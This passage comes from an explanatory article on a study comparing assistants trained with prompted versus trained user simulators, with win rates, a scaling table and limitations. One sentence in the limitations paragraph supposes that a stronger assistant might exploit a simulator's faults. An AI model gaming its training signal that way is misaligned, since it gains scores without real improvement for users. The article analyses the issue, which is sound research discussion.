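But the human study doesn't isolate the effect of training the simulator. The only prompted simulator it used was the simplest one, which wrote its own first messages, while the trained simulator started from real ones, so some of the advantage could come from the real first messages. The researchers' other test, WildBench, separates these two effects. It consists of 1,024 difficult requests from real WildChat conversations, and each assistant writes the next reply. Three judge models check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements,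 and the assistant that meets more of them wins.

The assistant trained with the simplest simulator had a win rate of 55.4% against the original assistant. Using real first messages raised this to 59.9%, random characters to 61.3%, and the trained simulator to 68.4%. The assistant from the trained simulator also beat the one from the prompted simulator with real first messages 60.0% of the time. Those two simulators differ only in their follow-up messages, so realistic follow-ups also matter.

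In creative writing, the assistant from the trained simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one from the simplest prompted simulator, but there was no significant difference in maths or coding. Unlike the correctness of a maths answer, the quality of a story depends on what the user wants and how they react to a draft.

### Making the simulator larger

Suh and colleagues then varied the model behind the simulator, which measures what a developer gains from using a stronger model to simulate users. The prompted simulators all used real first messages and random characters. The win rates are against the original assistant on WildBench.

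| Simulator | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen2.5-14B | 61.3 |
| Prompted Qwen3-14B | 60.0 |
| Prompted Qwen3-32B | 63.3 |
| Trained Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 |
| Trained Qwen2.5-14B | 68.4 |
| Trained Qwen2.5-32B | 75.0 |

The Qwen3 models are much more capable than Qwen2.5-14B on ordinary benchmarks, but they weren't reliably better as prompted simulators. Even the smallest trained simulator did better than the largest prompted one. The researchers suspect that a stronger prompted model writes more fluently without becoming more representative, while a larger trained model learns more about how users write. If so, scale helps only when the model is trained to imitate users. All the trained simulators started as instruction-tuned models, so assistant training didn't prevent them from learning to do this.

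The contrast is less sharp than the researchers suggest. The assistant from the prompted Qwen3-32B beat the one from Qwen3-14B 53.3% of the time (95% interval about 50.6 to 56.0%), so size may have helped a little. Among the trained simulators, going from 7B to 14B made almost no difference, and nearly all the gain came from going to 32B.

That pattern is also hard to reconcile with their explanation. Perplexity on real users' messages improved from 4.85 to 4.22 between the 7B and 14B simulators and only from 4.22 to 4.01 between 14B and 32B, yet the assistant improved more in the second step. This may be due to chance, because the researchers trained one copy of the assistant with each simulator and their intervals don't include the variation between training runs.

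The scaling results also rest entirely on model judges, since none of the 283 participants used an assistant trained with a 7B or 32B simulator. WildBench's requests and the trained simulators' data both come from WildChat, which could favour those simulators over the prompted ones. The assistants were small, with 3 billion parameters in the main experiments. The first results also held for an assistant with 1.5 billion, but a much stronger one might have less to learn from either kind of simulator and might be better at exploiting a simulator's faults.

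A developer with real conversations may not need a simulator to train an assistant. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant to write single replies within real WildChat conversations, using the same judges. On WildBench, it beat the original assistant 67.9% of the time and practically tied with the assistant that had learned from the 14B trained simulator. WildBench favours this method because it also tests single replies to real conversations. In whole simulated conversations, the assistant that had learned from the trained simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100 with every simulator it talked to. No human test compared the two assistants.

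### What a simulated test can show without people

An unrepresentative simulator can still find faults in an agent. If a customer could plausibly have sent a message, and the agent responds by cancelling the wrong order, the agent has a fault that the developer should fix. A fluent simulator is enough for finding such faults, because the result doesn't depend on how common the messages are. A test that finds no faults is much less informative, since the simulated users may never do the things that would trigger one.

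A large difference between two agents is also worth taking seriously if it appears with several kinds of simulator, not just prompted models from different companies, which tend to make the same mistakes. Suh and colleagues show how much the kind of simulator matters. The table gives the judges' scores, out of 100, for assistants talking to simulated users.

| Simulated user in the test | Assistant from simplest prompted simulator | Assistant from trained simulator |
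|---|---|---|
| Simplest prompted simulator | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Trained simulator | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Simulator trained on later WildChat data | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The prompted simulator scored both assistants about 20 points above the original assistant's 68.5, so a developer who tested with it would have thought them equally good. People, however, saw no improvement in one of them. The trained simulators had shown this difference before people confirmed it. This is only one case, but testing with a simulator that wasn't used in training takes little effort, and it shows when an assistant has improved only with the simulator it was trained on.

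Simulated tests can't provide a trustworthy success rate without people. For example, when GPT-4o's score fell by 17 points with UserLM-8b as the user, more simulated conversations could have made both scores more precise, but couldn't have shown which was closer to the truth. About 100 conversations with representative human users would estimate the real rate to within roughly 10 points. They would cost about $600, based on the $5 to $7 per human conversation in *SimulatorArena*.
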